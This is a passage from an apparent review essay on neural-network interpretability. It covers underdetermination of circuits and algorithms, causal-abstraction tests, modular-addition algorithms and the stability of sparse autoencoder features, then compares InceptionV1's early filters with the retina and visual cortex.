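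That is a fair defence of studying training, but knowing the training recipe doesn't replace examining the trained network. Davies and Khakzar object that applying Marr's levels to the learning process doesn't reveal what the trained network represents or which algorithm it has learned. Nobody could work out from InceptionV1's recipe that one of its units responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, or that its ten main curve detectors leave two large gaps.

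The recipe is also much harder to find in a brain, where nobody wrote down the objective. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* explains that infinitely many objectives can have the same optimal weights. For example, with a single weight w, both (w − 3)² and (w − 3)⁴ are smallest at w = 3, so the final value can't show which one the system was minimising. Comparing models with brains may not help much either. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large study in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well.

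Training can instead be added as another level of description. In 2012, Poggio proposed adding two levels to Marr's scheme, one for how a system learns and one for how evolution shaped that learning. Vilas and colleagues mention the idea cautiously, because the constraints on learning in animals don't easily apply to artificial networks. For InceptionV1, a level for learning would at least let the explanation cover how the curve detectors arose as well as how they work.

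## Whether the evidence singles out one description

Several training objectives can produce the same edge filters, and several algorithms can produce the same outputs. Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one theory. Researchers searching for circuits and algorithms often assume that, with full access to a network, only one description will fit the evidence.

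### Two algorithms with the same answers

The network in the earlier example reports whether two curves, each bulging up or down, bulge the same way. Let A be 1 if the left curve bulges up and 0 if it bulges down, and let B do the same for the right curve. The network has to detect when exactly one of A and B is 1, a function called exclusive or (XOR).

One algorithm computes whether at least one of the two curves bulges up and whether both do, and outputs "different" if the first is true but the second is not. Another computes whether only the left curve bulges up and whether only the right one does, and outputs "different" if either is true. The two algorithms give the same output for all four possible inputs but share no intermediate variables.

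A single network can contain both. Imagine one with four hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, A + B),  u₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)

v₁ = max(0, A − B),  v₂ = max(0, B − A)

The network answers "different" when u₁ − 2u₂ + v₁ + v₂ is greater than 0.5. The u units carry out the "at least one but not both" algorithm, and the v units carry out the other. The network still gets every answer right if we delete only the u units or only the v units. A researcher who accepts any part that reproduces the behaviour on its own will therefore find two circuits and two algorithms.

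An interchange intervention is a stricter test, and in this case it removes the ambiguity. The base input is one in which only the right curve bulges up, and the intervention replaces its u₁ with the value from a source input in which neither curve does. According to the "at least one but not both" algorithm, the answer should change to "same". But v₂ is still 1, so the total is 1 and the network still answers "different". The algorithm therefore fails as an account of the whole network, which runs both procedures and adds the results.

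### Counting every explanation of a small network

Better tests don't always single out one description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR that was small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave perfect answers. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activity. On average, a circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels. The unit u₁ above shows how this can happen. Its value is 0, 1 or 2, so it can be labelled OR if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, and AND if we set it between 1 and 2.

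Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms to neurons that matched their variables. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. Both algorithms therefore passed the strict test in a real trained network, although the same test had settled the toy example.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect match. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers.

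These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two places as two conflicting explanations. The networks also had spare capacity. When the researchers trained one network on several logic gates, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly as they added gates, up to about four. InceptionV1 uses its early units for a thousand categories of photograph, so it may have fewer competing explanations, but it is far too large for anyone to check this by enumeration.

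### When the map does the algorithm's work

Whether an algorithm passes the test of causal abstraction depends on the map between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it.

The proof makes further assumptions, which the researchers consider reasonable. The set of inputs must be countable, as it is for text and digital images. Every layer must respond to different inputs with different activity, and for every possible answer, some activity in that layer could produce it. The network also needs enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

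Under these conditions the map can work like a lookup table. Each input produces its own pattern of activity, so the map can match that pattern to the values the algorithm would give its variables. After the researchers swap the value of one variable, the map has to turn the altered set of values back into network activity. The result can be activity that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The test then succeeds even if the network never computed the variable.

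Sutter and colleagues show that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used Geiger and colleagues' task of judging whether two pairs are alike. In their version, each item is a list of four numbers and the network has three layers. They compared maps that used individual neurons, maps that could rotate a layer's axes, and nonlinear maps that were themselves small neural networks.

Rotations gave the same pattern that Geiger and colleagues had found. For the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results, accuracy was substantially lower in the third layer than in the first. With the nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

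The same thing happened with Pythia, a family of open language models. The task was to name the recipient at the end of a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. A nonlinear map matched a simple algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes tested, although only the two larger sizes learn the task when trained. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated form, but without the restriction to linear maps, a match is no longer evidence of anything. There is no accepted rule for how much complexity to allow.

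This weakens any claim, based on comparing such scores, that early layers are especially readable. The scores from rotations show that the pairwise verdicts are in a simpler form in the first layer than in the third, not that the third lacks them, because a stronger map recovers them from both. That difference is still a fact about the network, but it could reflect the order in which the network computes. By the third layer, the network may have merged the two verdicts into an answer and may no longer need them separately.

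The case for edge filters and curve detectors is largely unaffected. A first-layer kernel in InceptionV1 acts directly on pixels, so nobody needs to learn a map to interpret its inputs. Olah and colleagues followed the weights from edges to curves and rebuilt the curve detectors by hand. It helped that these units are close to an input people already understand, but that is a narrower advantage than being readable by every method.

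### One algorithm or two for modular addition

Researchers have found different algorithms in networks trained on the same task. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. Modulo 6, the numbers run from 0 to 5 and then start again, so 4 + 5 = 3.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on modular addition placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles, a method later named the clock. For example, modulo 6, the numbers are 60 degrees apart, so 1 and 3 lie at 60 and 180 degrees. The clock adds these angles to get 240 degrees, the position of 4. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then found networks that averaged the two points instead, a method they called the pizza. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 120 degrees. The numbers 0 and 4 also sum to 4, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction,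 at 300 degrees, so later units have to treat opposite directions as the same answer. Training settings influenced which method a network learned, and some networks learned both.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both methods are versions of a single strategy, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders on division by 2 and by 3 are enough to identify it modulo 6. For example, 4 + 5 is odd, so the answer must be 1, 3 or 5. It is also a multiple of 3, so the answer must be 0 or 3. Only 3 is in both sets. A set such as {0, 3}, whose members share a remainder, is a coset.

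A neuron can use a cosine wave to select a coset. For the integers from 0 to 5, cos(2π · 2x/6) equals 1 at x = 0 and x = 3 and −0.5 at the other four, so a threshold at zero leaves only the coset {0, 3}.

A prime modulus such as 7 has no smaller remainders to use, but waves still work approximately. A wave with two cycles around the circle is positive at 0, 3 and 4, with values of 1, 0.62 and 0.62. A wave with three cycles is positive at 0, 2 and 5. Only 0 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets and the whole method the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. To find a + b, the network shifts the waves so that they all peak at the right answer. It then scores each candidate k by adding them up:

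score(k) = Σ_f cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)

Here n is the modulus and f is the number of cycles. With n = 7 and waves of two and three cycles, the right answer scores 2 and the closest rival scores 0.40. More waves widen the gap, and a network needs few of them. The researchers prove a bound under which ten randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance of a gap greater than half the number of frequencies when n = 59, and 17 do so when n = 1,000.

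Tests of the theory covered transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In a wide range of settings, replacing the activity of every first-layer neuron with a fitted wave did not reduce accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus n. For n = 66, which has several divisors, the networks tended to learn frequencies that select exact cosets. However, networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the input numbers used about n/2 frequencies, and later layers of the transformers also contained more complicated waves.

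Part of the unification comes from a loose definition. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any wave-like neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so the theorem adds little to the finding that the neurons are wave-like. Unrestricted maps have a similar problem, because a loose enough description will fit many networks. But the experiments could have refuted the predictions that the neurons are wave-like and that the number of waves grows slowly.

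It is unclear which of Marr's levels the shared description belongs to. The main text calls it an "abstract algorithm" and compares it to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of connections that programmers can implement with different data structures. An appendix calls it a computational-level solution. But the computational description of these networks is addition modulo n and the reason for doing it, which a lookup table of all possible sums also satisfies. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem also specifies a representation (waves) and a procedure (finding where their peaks coincide), so it is better described as algorithmic, at a coarser level of abstraction than the clock and the pizza. The original theorem does contribute at the computational level by explaining why combining several partial answers gives the right total.

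On this reading, the networks share one algorithm when we describe them coarsely but use different ones when we look at how they combine the two inputs. These descriptions are compatible, so a researcher who asks for the one correct algorithm first has to say how much detail it should include.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

The candidate variables in larger networks usually come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so it matters whether SAEs find what the network has learned. As a control, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, using model sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each SAE, another language model wrote explanations of 100 features from text that activated them. It then used each explanation to judge whether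 highlighted words in new examples activate the feature.

For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared. Random weights apparently preserve enough of the regularities in text for an SAE to find features that are easy to explain. However, features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found what training adds, but they don't conclude that SAEs miss it.

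All these networks process text, but the concern applies at least as much to early vision. Sparse coding finds edges in raw photographs without any network, so an SAE might also find edge-like features in an untrained classifier. The matching control for Gorton's curve features would be an SAE trained on InceptionV1 with random weights.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They kept random values for either its directions or the weights that determine when a feature is active, or limited how far the directions could move from a random start, and trained everything else. On language models, these constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the constrained SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones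 0.72. The limit on movement still left room to learn, because a direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can turn by up to 37 degrees. Even so, the comparison shows that high scores on these tests don't establish that a set of features is the network's own.

The same researchers also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions while reproducing 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three types recovered almost none.

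### Features that change from run to run

An SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If SAEs recovered features that already existed in the network, two runs with different seeds should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in identical order and changed only the seed. They matched features between the two runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). In a layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the runs shared 42% of their features. In the larger Llama 3 8B, using SAEs with 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

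Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Recurrence therefore distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which interpretability scores may not do.

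The results also count against the idea that features are generally more stable in early layers. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between runs in the earlier layers and the last layer than in the middle layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that instability generally fell with depth in GPT-2 and in Google's Gemma 2, though not in every Pythia model. These findings show that being close to the input does not guarantee stable features, but they provide little evidence about visual edges, because the first layers of a language model process words.

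Many unstable features lay in subspaces that did recur across runs. Suppose one run covers a plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another covers the same plane with those directions rotated by 60 degrees. Each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so no direction counts as shared by the usual threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data but caution that it may not explain every unstable feature. The recurrence of subspaces fits Fel and colleagues' argument for describing curve orientation with a block.

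The autoencoder's settings also matter, as they did for Gorton's curve features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when each input could activate 64 features, about 56% when it could activate 128, and almost none when it could activate 256.

### Restrictions that could leave one answer

Researchers can get closer to a single answer by restricting which descriptions they accept, but they then need a reason for the restriction other than wanting a single answer.

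There is a fairly good reason to require linear maps. Units take weighted sums, so the next layer can pick up a variable in one step if it lies along a direction. A map that needs ten layers to extract a variable may be doing something that the rest of the network never does. It would be reasonable to allow maps about as powerful as the layers that use the variable, though this could exclude a variable that the network unpacks gradually. This limit also wouldn't guarantee a unique explanation, because the many explanations of the XOR network needed only simple cut-offs on the activity of neurons.

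Another restriction is that a map must work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained their nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low, as one would expect if it had memorised the names. But their maps for the task with pairs did work on new examples, so the new cases must differ from the training data in a relevant way. The map should also fail on a network with random weights, since such a network can't have learned the algorithm.

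Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for the whole state of the network and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. In the four-unit example, this requirement would rule out each half as a complete explanation. They are less hopeful about choosing the simplest circuit, because simplicity did not single one out in their experiments and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

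Restricting an SAE can produce agreement between runs without making the features any truer. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a constraint that forces the weights that detect a feature to correspond to the direction that represents it. Runs with different seeds then agree more closely. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) criticises another method, which ties features to examples in the data, because the runs that seemed to agree had started from the same directions, so the agreement was present before training began.

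Even genuine agreement between SAEs may not show that they have found the true features. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that JumpReLU, a type of SAE that learns a separate threshold for each feature, was more stable than TopK. On artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK recovered many more of the true directions than JumpReLU. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but they give a reason to test whether stable features are also correct, using data whose true features are known.

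The structure of InceptionV1 justifies two restrictions on how researchers describe its curve detectors. A description has to preserve the combinations of activity that later units respond to, which can be read from the weights into the next layer. The circuits also repeat at each orientation with only small changes, so a good description should treat the orientations alike. Treating them alike would favour describing the whole family together, but it would give no reason to prefer one set of ten directions to the same set turned by a few degrees.

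## How far the comparison with the retina and visual cortex holds

Physiologists found edge detectors in the visual cortex by recording from a few cells at a time, and have since built working models of the retina. Interpretability researchers have far better access to the networks they study, so they might expect to understand the first layers at least as well. That expectation depends on how well neuroscientists understand early vision, and on whether the conditions that made early vision easier to understand also hold for trained networks.

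### Models of the retina

In an interview summarised in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister, a neurobiologist at Caltech, gave an optimistic account of the retina. He held that its function is fairly unambiguous. It turns light into neural signals, does some initial processing and supplies all of the brain's visual input. Signals run almost entirely forward. Researchers control the retina's input and know that the cells' electrical pulses, or spikes, are the output that matters, whereas in the middle of the brain they can't be sure which aspects of the activity matter. Compact models, which treat each neuron as a single point without branches, explained "something like 80%" of the variance in the retina's responses to natural scenes.

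Most of this also applies to the first layer of InceptionV1, which takes in pixels, passes signals only forward and supplies all the image information that later layers receive. But the 80% is an expert's estimate in conversation, not a measurement on a particular data set. Other specialists are less satisfied. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, say the understanding of how the retina handles natural stimuli is "still limited".

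The classical model of a ganglion cell applies one filter and then a threshold:

r = φ(K · x)

Here x is the image, K is the filter, φ is the threshold and r is the response. According to Virgili and Marre, this model works for some cell types and for simple stimuli such as uniform flashes, but it fails to generalise to natural scenes. One reason is that it can miss fine detail. Suppose a cell adds up the light from two neighbouring patches, and a fine grating makes one patch brighter than average (+1) and the other darker (−1). The sum is zero, the same as for a blank grey screen, yet many ganglion cells respond to detail finer than the centre of their receptive field. They could do so if each patch had its own intermediate cell with its own threshold, since max(0, 1) + max(0, −1) = 1. Units in InceptionV1's second layer similarly add the thresholded outputs of two opposite Gabor filters.

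Models with such an intermediate stage predict responses to briefly flashed photographs well, but predicting responses to natural movies seems to require at least three stages. *Unraveling neural coding of dynamic natural visual scenes* reports that networks with recurrent connections, which carry activity from one moment to the next, predict responses to movies better than purely feedforward networks.

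The intermediate stages of retinal models sometimes correspond to real cells. In *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) fitted a two-stage model to 40 minutes of ganglion cells' responses to random flicker. It predicted spikes 53% better than the classical model, and its internal units matched the properties of bipolar cells, which carry signals from the photoreceptors towards the ganglion cells. *Towards the Next Generation of Retinal Neuroprosthesis* (2020) describes similar matches in convolutional networks trained to predict the retina's output. These results are encouraging because the models recovered part of the retina's inner structure from its input and output alone.

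Virgili and Marre describe a contrasting case, in which a deep network correctly predicted a retinal response but analysing the network led researchers to the wrong mechanism. When a regular series of flashes stops, some ganglion cells respond to the missing flash. The researchers who analysed the network suggested that bipolar cells with different timing converge on the same ganglion cell. Later work traced the correct timing to an amacrine cell, a kind of inhibitory cell, whose synapses weaken with repeated use. This is an example, in a real circuit, of the underdetermination described in the previous section, and physiologists could resolve it only by studying the cells.

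*A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* sorts retinal studies by whether they examine how the circuit works, what it encodes or why it does so, a division close to Marr's. Circuit studies identified the cells, models of responses described what those cells compute, and efficient coding explained why many receptive fields have a centre and a surround. It is therefore hard to credit the success of retinal research to a single level of description.

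### What remains unexplained in V1

V1 has been harder to explain than the retina. In 2005 Matteo Carandini and seven colleagues, including Olshausen, published the review *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, which *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) still cites. Olshausen and Field have also questioned the standard account, even though their work on sparse coding helped explain the shape of simple cells' receptive fields. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* cites them when noting that many V1 neurons are neither simple nor complex cells, and that the classical models often fail to predict how these neurons respond to natural images.

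Since then, larger recordings and deep networks have improved the predictions. *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network* compared several kinds of model on about 2,500 neurons in mouse V1 and found that a convolutional network predicted their responses best. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses to new photographs was 0.71, after correction for the neurons' own variability.

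The correlation of 0.71 is further below Meister's figure than it looks. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variance explained, so 0.71 corresponds to about 50%. A model that explained 80% of the variance would have a correlation of about 0.89. The figures come from different animals, stimuli and methods, so they don't support a precise ranking, but they fit the view that V1 is less well understood than the retina.

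Even a perfect prediction of V1's responses wouldn't settle how V1 works. The best models are trained networks, and Virgili and Marre warn that there may be no simple description of what such a model computes. Neuroscientists who use deep networks to model V1 therefore face the same problem as interpretability researchers. Simpler models can still explain some properties of V1. Tring, Duan and Ringach (2022), in *ON/OFF domains shape receptive field structure in mouse visual cortex*, explain the local variety of receptive fields with a model in which each neuron adds up a few nearby signals, some responding to increases in light (ON) and others to decreases (OFF).

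The discovery that Gabor filters describe cells in V1 left many other cells there unexplained. Neuroscience therefore supports the hope that researchers can find meaningful features in an early stage of processing, but it gives much less reason to expect a complete account of that stage.

### From InceptionV1 to the mouse

Comparisons between brains and networks usually begin with something physiologists found first. The units described in *Curve Detectors*, for example, have well-known relatives in the animal brain. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes an exception, an unexpected family of fifteen fourth-layer units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other.

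The circuit is simple. The strongest weights into these detectors come from two groups of third-layer units, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. Every detector draws on the same two groups but arranges them differently in space. The weight from earlier unit k at position p is approximately

wₖ(p) ≈ hₖ · s_H(p) + lₖ · s_L(p)

Here hₖ and lₖ give the unit's share in the fine and coarse groups, and s_H and s_L are the spatial patterns of the two groups' weights. Suppose s_H is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and s_L is the reverse. An image with fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right scores 1 + 1 = 2. Fine texture on both sides scores 1 − 1 = 0. Swapping the two textures in the first image gives −2, which the threshold turns into zero.

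The detectors mainly help later units find the boundaries of objects. A sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background, so a change from fine to coarse detail is a useful clue. Similar detectors appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network.

Ding and colleagues later found neurons in mouse V1 that resemble these units. They recorded the neurons' responses to 5,100 photographs, then trained a network overnight to predict those responses. For each neuron, they used the network to generate an image that should excite the neuron most, plus 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of that image's predicted response. The next day they showed these images to the same mice.

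For many neurons, the receptive field had two parts. One part responded only to a particular pattern in a fixed place. The other responded to crops from anywhere in a larger sheet of texture, and usually responded best to finer detail than the fixed part did. Images built with this two-part structure produced 86% of the response to the freely generated images, compared with 31% for images built as if the whole field were a shifting texture.

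The researchers also ran simulated experiments on the trained models, filling objects and backgrounds with different gratings. Almost all model neurons (99.1%) responded most to an image that contained a boundary. For 39.2% of the neurons, the gratings on the two sides of the preferred boundary differed only in how fine they were. By contrast, most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating.

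Ding and colleagues write that their neurons closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors, but the two descriptions match only in outline. In InceptionV1 the weights for the fine and coarse sides are nearly mirror images, whereas in the mouse one side tolerates shifts and the other doesn't. The preference for boundaries between gratings was also found in a convolutional model of the mouse, and convolutional networks are known to develop such detectors, so the preference may come from the model. The recordings in live mice reduce this worry for the two-part structure but not for the grating experiment. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ding and colleagues suggested that universal representations govern both biological and artificial vision. They left this out of the published abstract, and in the discussion they say only that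 the two may share a feature for detecting boundaries. Generating the same kind of varied images for InceptionV1's fifteen units would be a more direct comparison.

If the match holds, it is between representations, so it supports universality at the algorithmic level. A plausible reason for it at the computational level is that textures often change at the edges of objects. The match provides no evidence that the implementations agree, because the mouse study doesn't identify two groups of input cells arranged like those in InceptionV1.

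The natural comparison for curve detectors is with V4, an area further along the visual pathway than V1, where many neurons respond to the curvature of an object's boundary. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* compares single units of an image classifier with V4 neurons. A network's early layers need not correspond one for one to the brain's early visual areas.

### Early filters depend on later layers

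The retina and V1 have different filters although both process the same scenes. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) reproduced this difference in a network trained to classify small grey photographs. Two convolutional layers represented the retina, and a varying number of further layers represented the brain. They narrowed the last retinal layer, much as the optic nerve carries signals from about a hundred million photoreceptors through only about a million fibres.

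When the second retinal layer had 32 channels (kernels each applied across the whole image), the same number as the layers around it, most of its filters were oriented. With four channels or fewer, its filters had a centre and a surround, and oriented filters appeared in the next layer. The oriented units drew on centre-surround units lined up along their preferred edge, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for V1. This required at least one convolutional layer after the retina. The first retinal layer had no clear structure in either case, so being closest to the pixels doesn't guarantee a readable filter.

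This may explain why Marr and Hildreth's round filter suits the retina but not the first layer of InceptionV1. InceptionV1's first two layers have the same number of channels, so it has no comparable narrowing and resembles the version of Lindsey and colleagues' network that learned oriented filters. Marr and Hildreth explained the filter as a way to find edges at a given scale, and their explanation doesn't include the limit on the number of fibres.

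The model retina's response also depended on the number of later layers, which represent the brain. With many later layers, the retina passed on the image almost unchanged. In the deepest network with one retinal channel, a linear formula explained 90% of the variance in the retina's output. With few later layers, the retina's response was less linear and preserved less of the image, but it made classes of object easier to tell apart. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a retina has to divide limited resources between transmitting the scene and extracting useful features, and that a large brain can extract the features instead.

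Real animals roughly fit this pattern. The most common ganglion cell in the mouse appears to detect predators overhead, while the most common one in primates is close to a linear filter. But species also differ in their surroundings and behaviour, and both kinds of cell occur in large and small animals.

Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, tested the idea with a different measure, training colour-image classifiers of two to five layers on the same pictures. One score measures how strongly a first-layer filter prefers one class of object:

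selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

μ_max is the filter's average activation for its preferred class, μ_rest is its average for the other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A filter with averages of 3 for aeroplanes and 1 for everything else scores about 0.5. Filters in the two-layer networks scored higher than those in the four- and five-layer networks. A simple linear classifier could also identify objects more accurately from the first layer of the two-layer networks. A method that can use more complicated boundaries did better with the deeper ones, so the information was present there but needed further processing.

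Slapik's networks were small, and the best reached only about 60% accuracy on new images. The reported differences are between two-layer networks and deeper ones, so adding layers to a network as deep as InceptionV1 might change very little. Slapik also found that class selectivity rose with more first-layer filters and fell with more object classes.

A stage's input doesn't determine its purpose, and this matters for the choice of level. To derive a first layer from the statistics of photographs, researchers also need to know how much processing follows it and how many channels are available. This is a difficulty for a computational theory that treats each stage separately, but not for one that includes these limits in its statement of the problem.

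### Three meanings of "fixed"

People often describe early filters as fixed, which can mean that they are innate, that they settle early in training, or that they stay the same while the system is in use. The retina and a network differ in all three respects.

Much of the retina's wiring is innate, a product of evolution. *Electrical synapses for a pooling layer of the convolutional neural network* points out that backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, seems irrelevant to a circuit that neither learns nor has the machinery to send errors backwards. Mice also develop many low-level visual responses before they open their eyes, and spontaneous waves of activity in the retina probably help shape them. InceptionV1's designers fixed its architecture in advance, but its first-layer weights started out random.

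This difference makes it easier to test a theory about purpose in a network. A neuroscientist who thinks that scarce optic nerve fibres produced centre-surround cells can't rerun evolution with a thicker nerve. Lindsey and colleagues could do the equivalent by changing one number and retraining their network. The difference also means we can't assume that a network unit has the same purpose as a similar retinal cell, because the retina evolved under selection for survival, while InceptionV1 was trained to label images correctly.

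A network's first filters might settle early, reaching their final form while later layers still have much to learn. Researchers could test this by saving copies of the network during training, freezing the first layer at each of those points and measuring how much the final accuracy drops. The substitution experiments with VOneNets and ConvNeXt cover the extreme case, in which the early filters never change. Both kinds of network still classified images well, so later layers can learn while the early filters stay fixed. But this doesn't establish when filters settle in an ordinary network, where all the layers learn together.

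Transfer, the reuse of layers in a new network or for a new task, is a separate matter. Engineers routinely start a new image classifier from the early layers of one trained on ImageNet. Some early features also arise independently from different data, such as the probable high-low frequency detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places. That makes reuse plausible, but two networks can have similar features and still combine them differently. For example, Lindeberg and colleagues' eight shapes worked well in ConvNeXt only when the other weights could adapt to them. Slapik also found that the first layer's filters varied with the depth of the network and the number of classes, which is another reason for caution.

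Explanations transfer unevenly in the same way. If someone copies InceptionV1's first five layers into a medical classifier and freezes them, the explanation of how the weights produce curve detectors still holds exactly, but the explanation of what the detectors are for may not. The new layers might use them to find the edge of a tumour instead of a wheel.

InceptionV1 applies the same filters to every image until someone retrains it. The retina adapts to the light level and the statistics of the scene over seconds to many minutes, and Virgili and Marre note that the filter researchers infer for a cell therefore depends on the stimuli they used. An algorithm for the retina has to include rules for these changes. Meister thought that a model with three variables could capture adaptation to light about 80% correctly, so the extra rules may be manageable. InceptionV1 needs no such rules, and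 one set of weights completely describes its implementation.

### Other differences between brains and networks

V1 is harder to explain than an early layer of InceptionV1 because it receives feedback from later visual areas and its cells connect to one another. Ding and colleagues found that, even among cells in the same layers of mouse V1, neurons receiving a connection tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the neurons sending it. The difference from nearby unconnected pairs was small and was based on only 19 sending neurons, but it suggests that a layer of cortex can contain several steps of processing. In InceptionV1, signals pass through each layer once, so the architecture gives researchers the order of the steps as a starting point for working out the algorithm. The difficulties with V1 are therefore weak evidence against explaining such a network from the bottom up.

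Cell types give biologists who study the retina an advantage, because a type recurs across the retina and from one animal to the next, which makes it a natural part to study. Biologists distinguish at least 32 types of ganglion cell in the mouse. Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues describe these types in *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding* as parallel pathways that each cover the whole visual field. The closest equivalent in a convolutional network is a channel, but a channel can be polysemantic, and researchers grouped InceptionV1's units into families by hand. The success of studying cell types therefore doesn't guarantee that single units, or families of them, are the right parts of a network to study.

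Convolutional networks have channels because they share weights across positions. Brains have no known mechanism for keeping the connections at different positions identical, so *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) says that these networks capture a structural principle of the visual cortex, not its literal mechanism. Weight sharing makes the implementation much easier to explain, because an explanation of one curve detector's weights applies across the whole image. But the features may not depend on weight sharing. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a version in which every retinal unit had its own weights, and centre-surround filters still appeared.

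Cells use energy to produce each spike, and Virgili and Marre report that theories assuming a limit on the number of spikes explain why ganglion cells divide into ON and OFF types. In Lindsey and colleagues' experiment, units with separate weights also divided into ON and OFF groups, although training did not penalize activity. A pair of opposite units preserves information that one unit would lose at its threshold, which may also be why InceptionV1's Gabor filters come in pairs. The brain and the network can thus represent the same thing for different reasons, so researchers who apply the biological reason to the network may describe its algorithm correctly but be wrong about the computational level.

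Noise also affects the choice of parts. Meister thought the brain uses huge numbers of neurons for a single variable, probably because one neuron can't represent it reliably. InceptionV1 always computes the same activations for the same image, so its features may be spread across neurons for other reasons, such as superposition. Physical constraints can shape the features themselves. *A Unifying Principle for the Functional Organization of Visual Cortex* reports that a network's representations became more brain-like and used fewer dimensions when training rewarded neighbouring units for responding alike. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained this way, so methods that find good parts in the cortex by looking at neighbouring cells have no obvious counterpart in them.

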